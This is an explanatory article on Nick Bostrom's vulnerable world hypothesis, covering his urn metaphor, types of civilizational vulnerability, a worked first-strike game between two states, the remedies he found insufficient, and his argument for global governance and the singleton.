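# Bostrom's case for global governance in the vulnerable world hypothesis, and the remedies he found insufficient

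## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the incentive to strike first

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless humanity first changes how it governs itself. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named and defined the idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He regards its truth as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable, on present evidence, to be confident that it is false. He mainly argues that if the world is vulnerable in this way, only much stronger policing inside states and much stronger governance between them would give civilization general protection. He also leaves open whether such powers would be desirable, all things considered.

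### The urn and the definition

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been gray (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. He uses "technology" broadly, so a scientific idea, an institutional design or an ideology could in principle also be a black ball.

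The exact hypothesis is more guarded than the picture. It holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization has by then sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition is a world order with three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** No state can watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
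- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable mechanism for solving coordination problems between states, above all where vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any ruler over states. Bostrom's term, the "semi-anarchic default condition", also covers disorder within states, where murders still happen even though governments everywhere forbid them.

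Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than 50 percent in world GDP lasting over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double that of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. In the Great Depression, world output fell by perhaps 15 percent and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom sets the threshold high, but well short of extinction, because he wants to know when the default would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. For example, someone who values living in a sovereign state might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

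Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In Type-1, mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, could cause it. His example, "easy nukes", is a world in which anyone can make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In Type-2b, many people each have reason to do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as drivers and electricity users would if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is. In Type-0, a technology carries a hidden risk, so even well-coordinated actors would choose to use it and would devastate civilization by accident.

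A Type-2a vulnerability exists when technology reaches a level at which powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, have incentives to do so. If only one in a million leaders able to launch a nuclear attack would ever choose to, a handful of nuclear powers would not be very alarming. The danger comes when a leader with ordinary concerns about national survival has good reason to launch.

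### "Safe first strike"

Bostrom's example of Type-2a is an altered Cold War. In the real one, the United States and the Soviet Union had together built more than 60,000 nuclear warheads by 1986. Many strategists largely credit the peace to secure second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after a first attack. Both sides had it by the mid-1960s. Before then, American war plans favored hitting the Soviet arsenal preemptively in a crisis much more than they did later. Missile submarines did the most to change this, because planners believed no attacker could find and sink the whole fleet in a first strike.

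The other ways of protecting an arsenal had drawbacks. For a time, the United States kept nuclear bombers in the air at all times, which was expensive and raised the risk of an accidental or unauthorized attack. Enough hardened silos would protect one side's missiles, but a force that large would also threaten to disarm the other side. The Soviet Union did not deploy road-mobile launchers until 1985.

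Suppose that submarines were easy to track, and that warheads were more fragile, so that one explosion destroyed others across a much wider radius. Suppose too that missile launches were very hard to detect, so that neither side could plan to fire its own missiles while the enemy's were still in flight. Whoever struck first might then survive fairly well, or at least believe so, and the side that waited would be destroyed. Bostrom and van der Merwe add in *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021) that if the weapons were also easy to hide, the two sides could not verify an agreement to give them up.

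These changes all work through fear, but Bostrom also considers one in which a large nuclear attack brings economic gains. New manufacturing or energy technology might make raw materials far more valuable, or population growth might make farmland a vital resource again. Some scholars of international relations think that conquest has become less and less profitable in the post-industrial era and that this has helped keep the peace. If they are right, a technology that reversed the trend would remove one of the restraints on war.

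Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period of the Cold War when the Americans knew where each Soviet submarine was, in port or at sea. If that memory is accurate, the Soviet second strike was less secure than most strategists supposed. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined technologies that might expose missile submarines today, including quantum and space-based sensors, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar improves detection. Sanchez judges the improvement incremental and a real threat to the submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. This is reassuring about nuclear weapons, but it has little bearing on the other areas where Bostrom thinks a similar problem could arise, such as biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing, swarms of killer drones or artificial intelligence.

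### A two-state game

Bostrom gives no numbers for these incentives, so this reference illustrates them with a simple game of its own, using invented payoffs. Two states each choose to hold or to strike. If both hold, each gets 0. A state that holds while the other strikes gets −100. A state that strikes alone gets *g*. If both strike, each is equally likely to strike first, so each expects (*g* − 100)/2.

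Let *p* be the chance, in one state's estimation, that the other will attack. Holding is then worth −100*p*. Striking is worth (1 − *p*)*g* + *p*(*g* − 100)/2. The two are equal at

*p\** = −2*g* / (100 − *g*)

and above that threshold striking is the better choice.

Two standard quantities, "fear" and "greed", help interpret the results. Valencia-Romero and Grogan (2024), in *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*, describe fear as what a player loses by cooperating rather than defecting when the other player defects, and greed as what a player gains by defecting on a partner who cooperates. (They also divide both by the range of payoffs, which doesn't change their signs.) Here fear is (*g* + 100)/2, and greed is *g*.

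| Case | *g* | Fear | Greed | Striking is better if the other's chance of attacking exceeds | Payoff to each if both strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe first strike | −10 | 45 | −10 | about 18% | −55 |
| Secure retaliation | −95 | 2.5 | −95 | about 97% | −97.5 |
| Gain from attack | +5 | 52.5 | +5 | always better | −47.5 |

In the first case greed is negative. Attacking a peaceful neighbor lowers a state's payoff by 10, perhaps through fallout and a wrecked world economy, so neither state wants a war. Yet a one-in-five suspicion that the other will attack is enough to start one. Fear is the only motive for attacking here, so reassurance can prevent war if it brings each side's suspicion below 18 percent, where holding is again the better choice.

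Secure retaliation nearly removes fear as a motive for striking first. A first strike would spare a state almost no harm, so the state would have to be almost certain that it was about to be attacked before launching one. Both states are exactly as well armed and distrustful as before, but the value of striking first has fallen from −10 to −95.

When attacking brings a gain, reassurance doesn't help, because a state that is completely sure of its neighbor's good intentions still does better by striking. Both states therefore strike and end up with −47.5 each, although both could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the way out is an enforceable agreement or a change in the payoffs. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, similarly distinguish preemptive from predatory incentives for war. They also find that once states are unsure what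 their rivals will do, adding weapons no longer reliably deters attack.

The idea of a threshold goes back to the strategists of the early nuclear age. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, written at the RAND Corporation, called it the "critical risk": the probability of an enemy attack above which a state would rather attack first. His version assumes that a state that decides to strike always manages to strike first, which, on the payoffs above, would lower the first threshold from 18 percent to 10. Ellsberg used the idea to criticize the policy of placing unprotected American missiles in Europe. The missiles would add a little to American retaliation, but a surprise attack could easily destroy them, so their main effect would be to make an American first strike more effective. Moscow would then have more to lose by waiting and Washington more to gain by striking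 first, which would lower the critical risk for both.

The threshold also explains why such a situation can look calm until it fails. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could end up in a war that neither wanted because each feared the other's fear. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* opens with a householder and a burglar who meet at night, both armed and both preferring that the burglar leave. Schelling (1980) found that if both players calculate, and both know the basic chance that the other will attack by mistake or irrationally, the result is all or nothing rather than a gradual build-up of suspicion.

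The illustration behaves the same way. If *g* = −10 and each state has a 15 percent chance of attacking irrationally, holding is worth −15 and striking −16.75, so both hold and the danger stays at 15 percent a side. At 20 percent, holding is worth −20 and striking −19, so both strike and war is certain. With secure retaliation, holding at 20 percent would still be worth −20 but striking would be worth −95.5, so both would hold. The gradual spiral does appear in Schelling's analysis when the players act from nerves rather than calculation, each becoming more likely to shoot as the other looks more frightened. It can also arise between rational players who have to rely on imperfect warning systems.

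People disagree about how close the real Cold War came to either kind of failure. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, while the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the danger was always very low. Whoever is right, Bostrom argues that the odds depended partly on technical facts that nobody chose, and that the next powerful weapon may have technical features that make the odds worse.

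### When the harm is only a risk

A Type-2a vulnerability does not require that anyone intend destruction. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. But in 1954 American scientists predicted a yield of about 6 megatons for a thermonuclear test named Castle Bravo and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Bostrom calls the scenario in which the error was in the atmospheric calculation instead, and the atmosphere burned, "Castle Bravissimo".

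This would resemble Type-0 if it were a pure miscalculation. Bostrom then changes the case so that the scientists had found a 1 percent chance of ignition and would have needed ten more years of study to settle the question. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted everybody to wait, but they would have feared that Hitler would not, and they might have decided that a 1 percent risk to all life was better than a Nazi monopoly on the bomb. Any disaster would be an accident, but the rivalry would have led them to run the risk. Bostrom therefore counts this version as Type-2a, with a probabilistic harm that falls on people who had no say in it.

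In a footnote, Bostrom names a race to build machine superintelligence as a possible modern equivalent. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and giving up the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks.

A single gamble with a 1 percent chance of devastation does not make devastation "extremely likely", as the hypothesis requires. It would take about 70 independent gambles at those odds to make devastation more likely than not, and about 230 to make it 90 percent likely. A race can therefore fit the definition of a Type-2a vulnerability and still fall far short of showing that the world is vulnerable in the full sense, unless the risks are much larger or the races keep recurring.

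### Four ways to stabilize the world

Even if the hypothesis is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed, because devastation is extremely likely only under certain conditions. Bostrom uses these conditions to identify possible ways to stabilize the world, by which he means changing its order enough that an existing vulnerability does not lead to catastrophe. The first condition is that technological development continues, so humanity could restrict it. The second is that the world remains in the semi-anarchic default condition, and each feature of that condition suggests a response: change what people and states want, so that their motives no longer vary so widely; build extremely effective preventive policing; or establish effective global governance. Bostrom sees only limited promise in restricting technology and changing motives. For a danger like "safe first strike", where states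 themselves have the incentive to attack, he looks to global governance.

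## Why Bostrom found the other remedies insufficient

Bostrom judges the alternatives to global governance by whether they would provide a general ability to stabilize the world, whatever kind of black ball came out of the urn. None of them meets that standard, but he still recommends several as partial protection. He writes that anyone trying to stabilize civilization in practice might be wise to start with these, in the fields where black balls seem most likely, before attempting anything as large as strong global governance.

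### Giving up technology

General technological relinquishment would require halting nearly all inventive activity everywhere, because Bostrom counts ideas and institutions as technology. He considers this unrealistic. He also thinks that if it worked, the resulting "permanent stagnation" would be an existential catastrophe, the same category as extinction, because humanity would lose most of what its future could hold.

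Vitalik Buterin (2023), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *My techno-optimism* that delaying technology by even ten years would do great harm. He points to a chart of life expectancy over the past century, in which the losses from the world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward are visible but far smaller than the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine. Yet when he asked his online followers whether a technology too dangerous for general use should go to a monopolist or be delayed ten years, they overwhelmingly chose the delay, whoever the monopolist was. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) also doubts that a halt would hold, because in any world short of totalitarianism, whoever found plausibly deniable ways to keep advancing would get ahead.

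Bostrom does favor giving up particular lines of research. Laser isotope separation, for example, could let a country enrich uranium with less energy and in a smaller plant. He argues that cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for the lost barrier to proliferation, and that the world would probably be better off if enrichment became harder.

In an earlier paper (2002), Bostrom stressed how difficult it would be to make any ban watertight. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, finds this too dismissive in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). He compares bans to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though a determined burglar can get in. He suggests that public opposition stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology simply by making them too expensive to develop. The comparison works for harms that a society can survive now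 and then, but less well for the self-replicating nanobots that Bostrom had in mind in 2002, where a single breach could be fatal.

Targeted restraint also requires knowing which technologies are dangerous. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random, when it would make more sense to look into the urn, find the black balls and leave them there. He proposes that researchers map the space of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and mark the risks on each branch. He compares the task to repairing a car. A car has tens of thousands of parts, but a good mechanic knows roughly what each group of parts does and which ones tend to wear out. Ćirković thinks technology must be mappable too, because even surprising inventions are developed and tested in steps that people can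 explain in terms of existing technologies.

Ćirković answers critics who think the space is too complex to map by arguing that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright said no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. But these examples hurt the proposal at least as much as they help it, because Wright was wrong about the future of his own invention, and a useful map would need many such forecasts to be right. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls the more alarming case of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the US Navy's weapons well, but said the atomic bomb would never go off.

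Publishing a good map would also be dangerous. Nielsen describes how Ted Taylor, a leading designer of nuclear weapons, said in an interview that a very simple kind of bomb was possible but withheld the details. A physicist who read the interview then worked out the design. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself increase risk by producing dangerous information. If the black ball were a decisive weapon, rival governments might use the map to decide what to build first.

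### Changing the order of arrival

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which he first stated in 2002, is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from nature or from other technologies. This can help even if every possible technology will eventually exist, because a defense that arrives before the weapon, or soon after it, can prevent a disaster. Delaying black balls also helps if civilization is gradually getting better at handling them.

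The original urn metaphor cannot represent this idea, because no one can predict a ball's color before drawing it. Bostrom therefore gives the balls textures that correlate with their colors, so people get some clue about what they are about to draw. Elastic bands join some of the balls, so that drawing one pulls out others. The urn is long and narrow, because some inventions have to come before others, and many rival prospectors reach into it at once. Ćirković gives too little weight to this revision when he complains that Bostrom treats invention as random.

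Scientists sometimes defend dangerous work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. Bostrom replies that if their work made no difference to when a discovery arrived, it would be a waste of time. He thinks even a month can matter, and some invented figures show why. Suppose that a new weapon carries a 1 percent chance of devastation each month until a defense is ready, and that the defense comes two years after the weapon. The total risk is about 21 percent. Delaying the weapon but not the defense by one month lowers the risk by 0.8 percentage points, and a year's delay lowers it to about 11 percent. If no defense ever comes, the risk reaches about 91 percent within twenty years, and a year's delay only postpones the disaster.

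For this reason Bostrom doesn't think differential development can deal with lasting vulnerabilities, where protection is much harder to develop than destruction, or where destruction keeps the advantage even after technology matures. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls the extreme cases "dominant recipes for ruin", meaning simple ways of causing catastrophe that are extremely hard to defend against, whatever other technologies exist. The only protection would probably be to suppress the branches of science that lead to them, which brings back the problems of relinquishment.

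It can also be hard to tell which technologies are protective. In 2002 Bostrom thought surveillance and even superintelligence were worth promoting because they might reduce many other risks. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default, and suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as a safety measure. Bostrom's 2019 advice is mostly about clearer cases. He opposes work on biological weapons, urges people to reconsider DNA synthesis machines, and wants more work on monitoring outbreaks, filtering air and detecting secret weapons programs.

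Between states, offensive weapons can discourage war and defensive ones can make it more likely. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds an early form of the remedy among the Mohists of China's Warring States era, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical. A defense that protected a city also discouraged attacks on it. Nuclear weapons separated protection from deterrence. As Nielsen points out, a second-strike force threatens another country with devastation in order to stop anyone from starting a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield would have protected Americans, but many analysts thought it would make an American first strike more likely.

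Securing a second-strike force counts as differential technological development against a Type-2a vulnerability, because what matters there is the effect on incentives. In the two-state game, it removed nearly all of the reason to strike first, without a world authority or any increase in trust. This is strong evidence that differential technological development can work against the kind of danger for which Bostrom wants global governance. He doesn't classify second-strike forces this way, and he designs his altered Cold War so that they are unavailable. States facing a new weapon could look for an equivalent of the missile submarine earlier and more deliberately than the superpowers did, but one may not exist. Deterrence by retaliation also leaves the weapons in place, along with the risk of accidental or unauthorized use.

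Someone also has to pay for protective technology. Bostrom addresses his advice to researchers, funders and regulators who care about the long term for altruistic reasons. Nielsen wants self-interest to work in the same direction, because safety is roughly a public good, which markets undersupply. He thinks neither Bostrom nor Buterin has solved the problem of aligning markets with protective technology. One standard answer is a Pigouvian tax, which charges producers for the harm they do to others, and Nielsen suggests considering an "AI danger tax" similar to a carbon tax. Such a tax could change what companies build, but in a Type-2a case the dangerous actors are usually states, which nobody is in a position to tax.

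Buterin's own version of the remedy, "d/acc" (decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), means building technologies that favor defense without giving more power to central authorities. Buterin argues that free and decentralized politics do best where defense is easy, and that where defense is hard, a war of all against all is likely to end in rule by the strongest. His example is an imagined pandemic in 2042. Air filters have already slowed the virus, and pocket testers warn people when it is nearby. About 60 percent of people wear masks when warned and stay home when infected, and the outbreak ends within two months. Buterin cites Bostrom's scenario of universal surveillance as an example of the centralized alternative, and objects that central authorities are often the source of the danger.

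The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety workers, who argued that if superintelligence is only a few years away, accelerating good technologies is not enough and someone also has to slow the bad ones. Buterin's first answer is legal liability, but he admits that it doesn't solve the problem of militaries. He considers them the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt them from safety rules. If something stronger proved necessary, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips might, for example, need three signatures every week from major international bodies to keep running, with at least one of those bodies unconnected to any military. The signatures would authorize either every chip or none, so nobody could keep one machine running while the rest were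 shut down.

This would be a narrow form of global governance. The signing bodies could stop every large AI system that used the chips by withholding a signature, but they would have no say over anything else. States would first have to agree to install the chips, and a state afraid of losing a race would have a reason to refuse.

Decentralization is still Buterin's goal. In "Balance of power", an essay from the end of December 2025, he treats protection against concentrated power as a key to safe progress, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies*. CoinMarketCap's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Decentralization To Prevent Power Concentration* describes the role of d/acc in that essay as making widely distributed power safer by building defenses that keep pace. In February 2026, he again opposed "indiscriminate acceleration", according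 to OneKey's *Vitalik Revisited Ethereum × AI* (2026).

### Changing what people and states want

How much preference modification could achieve depends on how many people would have to change. Bostrom expects it to do little against a Type-1 vulnerability. If any one willing person could destroy civilization, shrinking the apocalyptic residual would help only if nobody was left in it. Even "easy nukes" might require only one attacker in each of several hundred cities, which is still very few people. He estimates that halving the residual would plausibly cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

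The estimate rests on how uncertain everyone is about the next black ball. Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely for the number of attackers needed. Suppose this number lies somewhere in the *m* orders of magnitude below the present size of the residual. Halving the residual then prevents disaster only if the number needed is more than half the present size, and the chance of that is

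log₁₀(2) / *m*

which is 10 percent for *m* = 3 and 5 percent for *m* = 6. To halve the risk, the residual would have to shrink about 32-fold in the first case and 1,000-fold in the second.

Even 5 percent may be too hopeful. Bostrom imagines a technology that would let an average person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, with each about equally likely. Killing 15 percent of humanity, roughly 1.2 billion people, would take about 1,200 attackers in the mildest case and far fewer in the others. He also finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, is beyond deterrence. If they could all get the weapon, halving their number would still leave enough attackers to kill 15 percent in every case.

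Working on motives is more useful while only a few people can use the technology. A biological black ball might require expert skills and special equipment for its first few years. During that time, screening applicants to certain laboratories more closely could keep it away from destructive people and give others time to prepare more lasting defenses.

Ćirković would rather reduce the number of people who come to want such destruction. He argues that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, and calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect" after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye is an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. The argument relies heavily on this fictional case, so the size of the effect is a guess. Even if totalitarianism accounted for half the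 residual, ending it everywhere would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent on Bostrom's estimate, though there are plenty of other reasons to oppose it. The idea is also an argument against heavy policing, which might radicalize some of the people it is supposed to stop.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, almost everyone is tempted to take the harmful action. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction of a year's income but devastates civilization if half the world's people take it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 percent could tempt that many, given how little most people donate to global charity, though they may be willing to give up more to avoid doing harm than to do good. If a dramatic rise in altruism moved the threshold from 1 percent of income to 2, it would prevent disaster only if the saving fell between those two figures. Bostrom adds that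 slightly kinder people might also be more willing to support stronger governance, which would help indirectly.

Bostrom is more hopeful about Type-2a, because the actors may be only two superpowers or a few states. He writes that "safe first strike" would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He thinks changing the rivals' attitudes would be difficult, but easier than changing the minds of nearly everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

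The two-state game can show how much goodwill would be needed. In the case where a state gains 5 by attacking a peaceful rival, the rival loses 100. If each state also counts the other's payoff, with a weight of *w* relative to its own, the attack is worth 5 − 100*w* to the attacker, which is negative once *w* is above 0.05. A state will therefore leave a peaceful rival alone if it cares more than one-twentieth as much about the rival's losses as about its own.

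Fear is harder to remove. Striking first is still the better choice if the chance that the other state will attack exceeds

*p\** = (100*w* − 5) / (47.5(1 + *w*))

This threshold is about 10 percent when *w* is 0.1 and 26 percent when *w* is 0.2. It reaches 100 percent only when each state cares as much about the other's losses as about its own. Modest goodwill therefore removes the predatory motive but leaves the mutual fear of "safe first strike". Finland and Sweden are safe from each other partly because each knows the other is friendly. A government that becomes more peaceful gains little safety until its rival believes the change is real, and the rival also has to consider who might govern next.

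### Secrecy, access limits, deterrence and caution

Bostrom deals more briefly with several narrower measures, one of which is keeping dangerous knowledge secret. Before the American bomb project began, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded some colleagues not to publish their work on nuclear fission. In the "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard would have faced a dilemma, because his colleagues would have had little reason to stay silent unless he told them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. Other scientists would also have made the discovery eventually. States can't rely on secrecy either. Spies helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb, but Bostrom notes that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them.

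Limiting access works when a weapon needs something scarce, but not when it can be made from common materials, like the glass, metal and batteries of "easy nukes". In biotechnology, Bostrom would have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. He also suggests stricter checks on customers and on staff in certain laboratories. States can also limit each other's access. Nielsen gives the example of ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the advanced machines that print computer chips. In 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict its sales to China. Nielsen thinks a rival could take well over a decade to catch up, but a delay that one power imposes on another is unlikely to make either of them less suspicious.

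Deterrence fails against the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction even if they were certain to be caught. States are usually easier to deter, but not when they can safely strike first.

Greater caution could help with a Type-0 vulnerability if less careful people did not soon acquire the same technology. In a Type-2a race, it may let a less careful rival take the lead. Bostrom doubts that appeals for restraint will have much effect when the person taking the risk gets the profit or prestige and the whole world shares the danger. He writes that solving such cases may require stronger global governance.

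## Why Bostrom turned to global governance, and how it relates to a singleton

None of the partial remedies reliably restrains a state that has a strong reason to attack, and Bostrom turns to global governance to fill that gap. His case for it takes up only a few pages, and he doesn't number its steps, but they run roughly as follows:

1. In a Type-2a vulnerability, states have strong incentives to use a technology destructively, although every state would be better off if none did.
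2. Without effective global governance, states would plausibly fail to solve this collective action problem, because they have often failed to solve easier ones.
3. Stronger control inside a state's borders does not change the incentives between states, and it may make conflict between them worse.
4. Restricting technology, changing motives and the narrower measures give only partial protection.
5. Reliable protection therefore requires an authority above states, able to make them cooperate even when they have strong reasons to defect or to stay out.

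Premise 1 is an assumption. It describes the kind of case Bostrom has in mind, and he leaves open whether any future technology will fit the description.

Bostrom argues for premise 2 from history. States have always fought wars, and during the Cold War both superpowers accepted the risk of annihilation, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Disarming would even have saved money, since by his estimate the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms. This evidence makes failure likely but not certain, and he claims only that it is "plausible".

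Bostrom also argues for premise 3. A government that could watch all its citizens would still face the same rival with the same weapons. He adds that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. He allows that better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he finds it just as plausible that stronger domestic control would worsen Type-2a dangers as long as states have no reliable way to settle their disputes.

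Premise 4 depends on how much protection one demands. Someone who would settle for decent odds of safety in each case, like those that second-strike forces offered in the real Cold War, could accept the other premises and still reject the conclusion.

The conclusion is close to true by definition. Bostrom defines strong global governance as the capacity to reliably solve the gravest problems between states, so anything that did this would count, including a treaty system with no central office. To show that an actual authority is needed, he must also claim that voluntary agreements would break under strong incentives to defect, and his evidence for this is the same history that supports premise 2. He also assumes that an authority able to ban a weapon would do so and would not create new dangers, though he concedes in a footnote that it might create them. For example, world leaders with great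 powers of surveillance could turn out to be more prone to foolish decisions.

Bostrom thinks the strength of this reason for global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He does not judge whether the reasons against global governance are stronger.

### Banning a weapon and punishing its use

Bostrom calls the solution "trivial" once an effective authority exists, because the authority can forbid all states to use the technology destructively. For the "safe first strike" scenario, he sketches two designs. In one, the authority orders states to dismantle all their nuclear weapons and sends inspectors, who can be as intrusive as necessary to guarantee that nobody builds new ones. In the other, the authority keeps its own nuclear arsenal as a buffer against a "breakout", in which a state suddenly rearms. Without this arsenal, the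 first state to build a few bombs in a disarmed world would have a monopoly. Bostrom notes that disarmament might also have to cover conventional forces, to avoid upsetting the military balance.

Both designs take the weapons away from states. An authority could instead leave states armed and threaten to punish any that attacked. The two-state game shows how strong that threat would have to be. In the case where a state gains 5 by attacking a peaceful rival, let *F* be the expected penalty for attacking (the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity).

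Attacking a peaceful rival is now worth 5 − *F*, so any expected penalty above 5 makes it a bad move. Against a rival that is about to strike, however, attacking is worth −47.5 − *F* and holding is worth −100. Holding is better only if the expected penalty is above 52.5. Between 5 and 52.5, fear is the only remaining motive, and striking is the better choice if the chance that the other state will attack exceeds

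*p\** = (*F* − 5) / 47.5

| Expected penalty | Striking is better if the other's chance of attacking exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | always better |
| 10 | about 11% |
| 20 | about 32% |
| 40 | about 74% |
| above 52.5 | never better |

Modest sanctions would therefore stop a state from attacking for gain, but a frightened state might still strike first.

Even a penalty of 52.5 is too low if it can hurt only an attacker that survives. When both states attack, each has an even chance of being devastated, and a devastated state has little left to lose, so the penalty for the survivor has to exceed 105. That would leave the survivor with less than −100, which means that winning the war and being punished would have to be worse than being destroyed. A frightened government would also have to believe that the authority would do this to a nuclear power that had just won a war. If the threat failed to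 prevent an attack, punishing the attacker afterward would not save the victims.

Removing the weapon is more reliable because the authority can act before an attack. Inspectors who find a secret bomb factory can close it, and their presence also lowers each state's estimate of the chance that its rival will attack. An expected penalty of only 20 would be enough if inspections kept that estimate below 32 percent. However, the authority might miss a new weapon if it were easy to hide, and a state that got away with hiding one would gain far more in a disarmed world than in an armed one.

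### What the authority would have to do

In Bostrom's account, the global authority would need the power to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulate races to develop potential black balls, and manage the worst tragedies of the commons. It would not need to make states cooperate on many other issues. His argument also does not require the authority to always use fully legitimate means, though he grants that people may want legitimacy for other reasons.

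Bostrom says that, for the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis, a single dominant superpower would in theory be enough if it could impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency. He adds in a footnote that if one state had that much power, a weak or latent form of global governance would presumably exist already. His argument is mainly about what an authority can do, not who should run it. The remark also doesn't address how a superpower would reach such dominance, and a rival that saw this happening might attack while it still could.

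Global governance could be enough by itself to deal with "safe first strike", because only states hold the weapons in that scenario. It might also be enough for severe climate change. Emissions take time to build up, so governments can penalize polluters afterward, and the few who escape penalties do little harm.

Preventive policing becomes necessary when individuals or small groups can cause the destruction. Bostrom imagines a pathogen that could kill billions in a single malicious release. Every state would have to watch its people closely enough to stop anyone from preparing a release. A state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would put all the others at risk, and Bostrom compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. The world would therefore need both preventive policing and global governance to make sure that every state did the policing.

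Bostrom illustrates what this might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI software analyzes the recordings and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name on purpose, as a reminder of how people could use such a system. He estimates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP if it cost about $140 per person per year.

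### Why not wait for the danger to appear?

Bostrom doubts that waiting until a black ball came into view would leave enough time to establish global governance. Governments would have to understand why they needed an agreement, answer objections, negotiate the terms and set up institutions to carry them out. Holdouts and domestic opposition can delay this for decades, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.

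The warning could be short, or it could come too late if people could deny the danger or if nobody could explain it in public without spreading dangerous information. A threat worse than nuclear weapons might make states more willing to cooperate, but it might also give them stronger reasons to cheat or stay out. Bostrom therefore recommends using periods of relative peace to build better ways of resolving international disputes.

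Bostrom thinks states could have only hours or days of warning before they needed preventive policing, for example if a blogger explained how anyone could turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon. States might build a surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it would carry a risk even if nobody intended to switch the rest on.

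The timing argument is a good reason not to count on a last-minute agreement, but it also makes Bostrom's remedy harder to achieve, because governments would have to act while the danger is hypothetical and they have less reason to give up power. Holdouts and domestic opposition would slow them down then too. Bostrom writes that without incontrovertible evidence of a vulnerability, the will to act may never appear. Starting early would also expose people to the dangers of a world authority for longer, perhaps to guard against a black ball that doesn't exist.

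### The singleton

Bostrom was interested in such an authority long before he wrote about the urn. The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, writes that Bostrom has consistently pointed out future problems that more governance could help with. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) borrows the mathematical term for a set with only one member to name a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy. It can also effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

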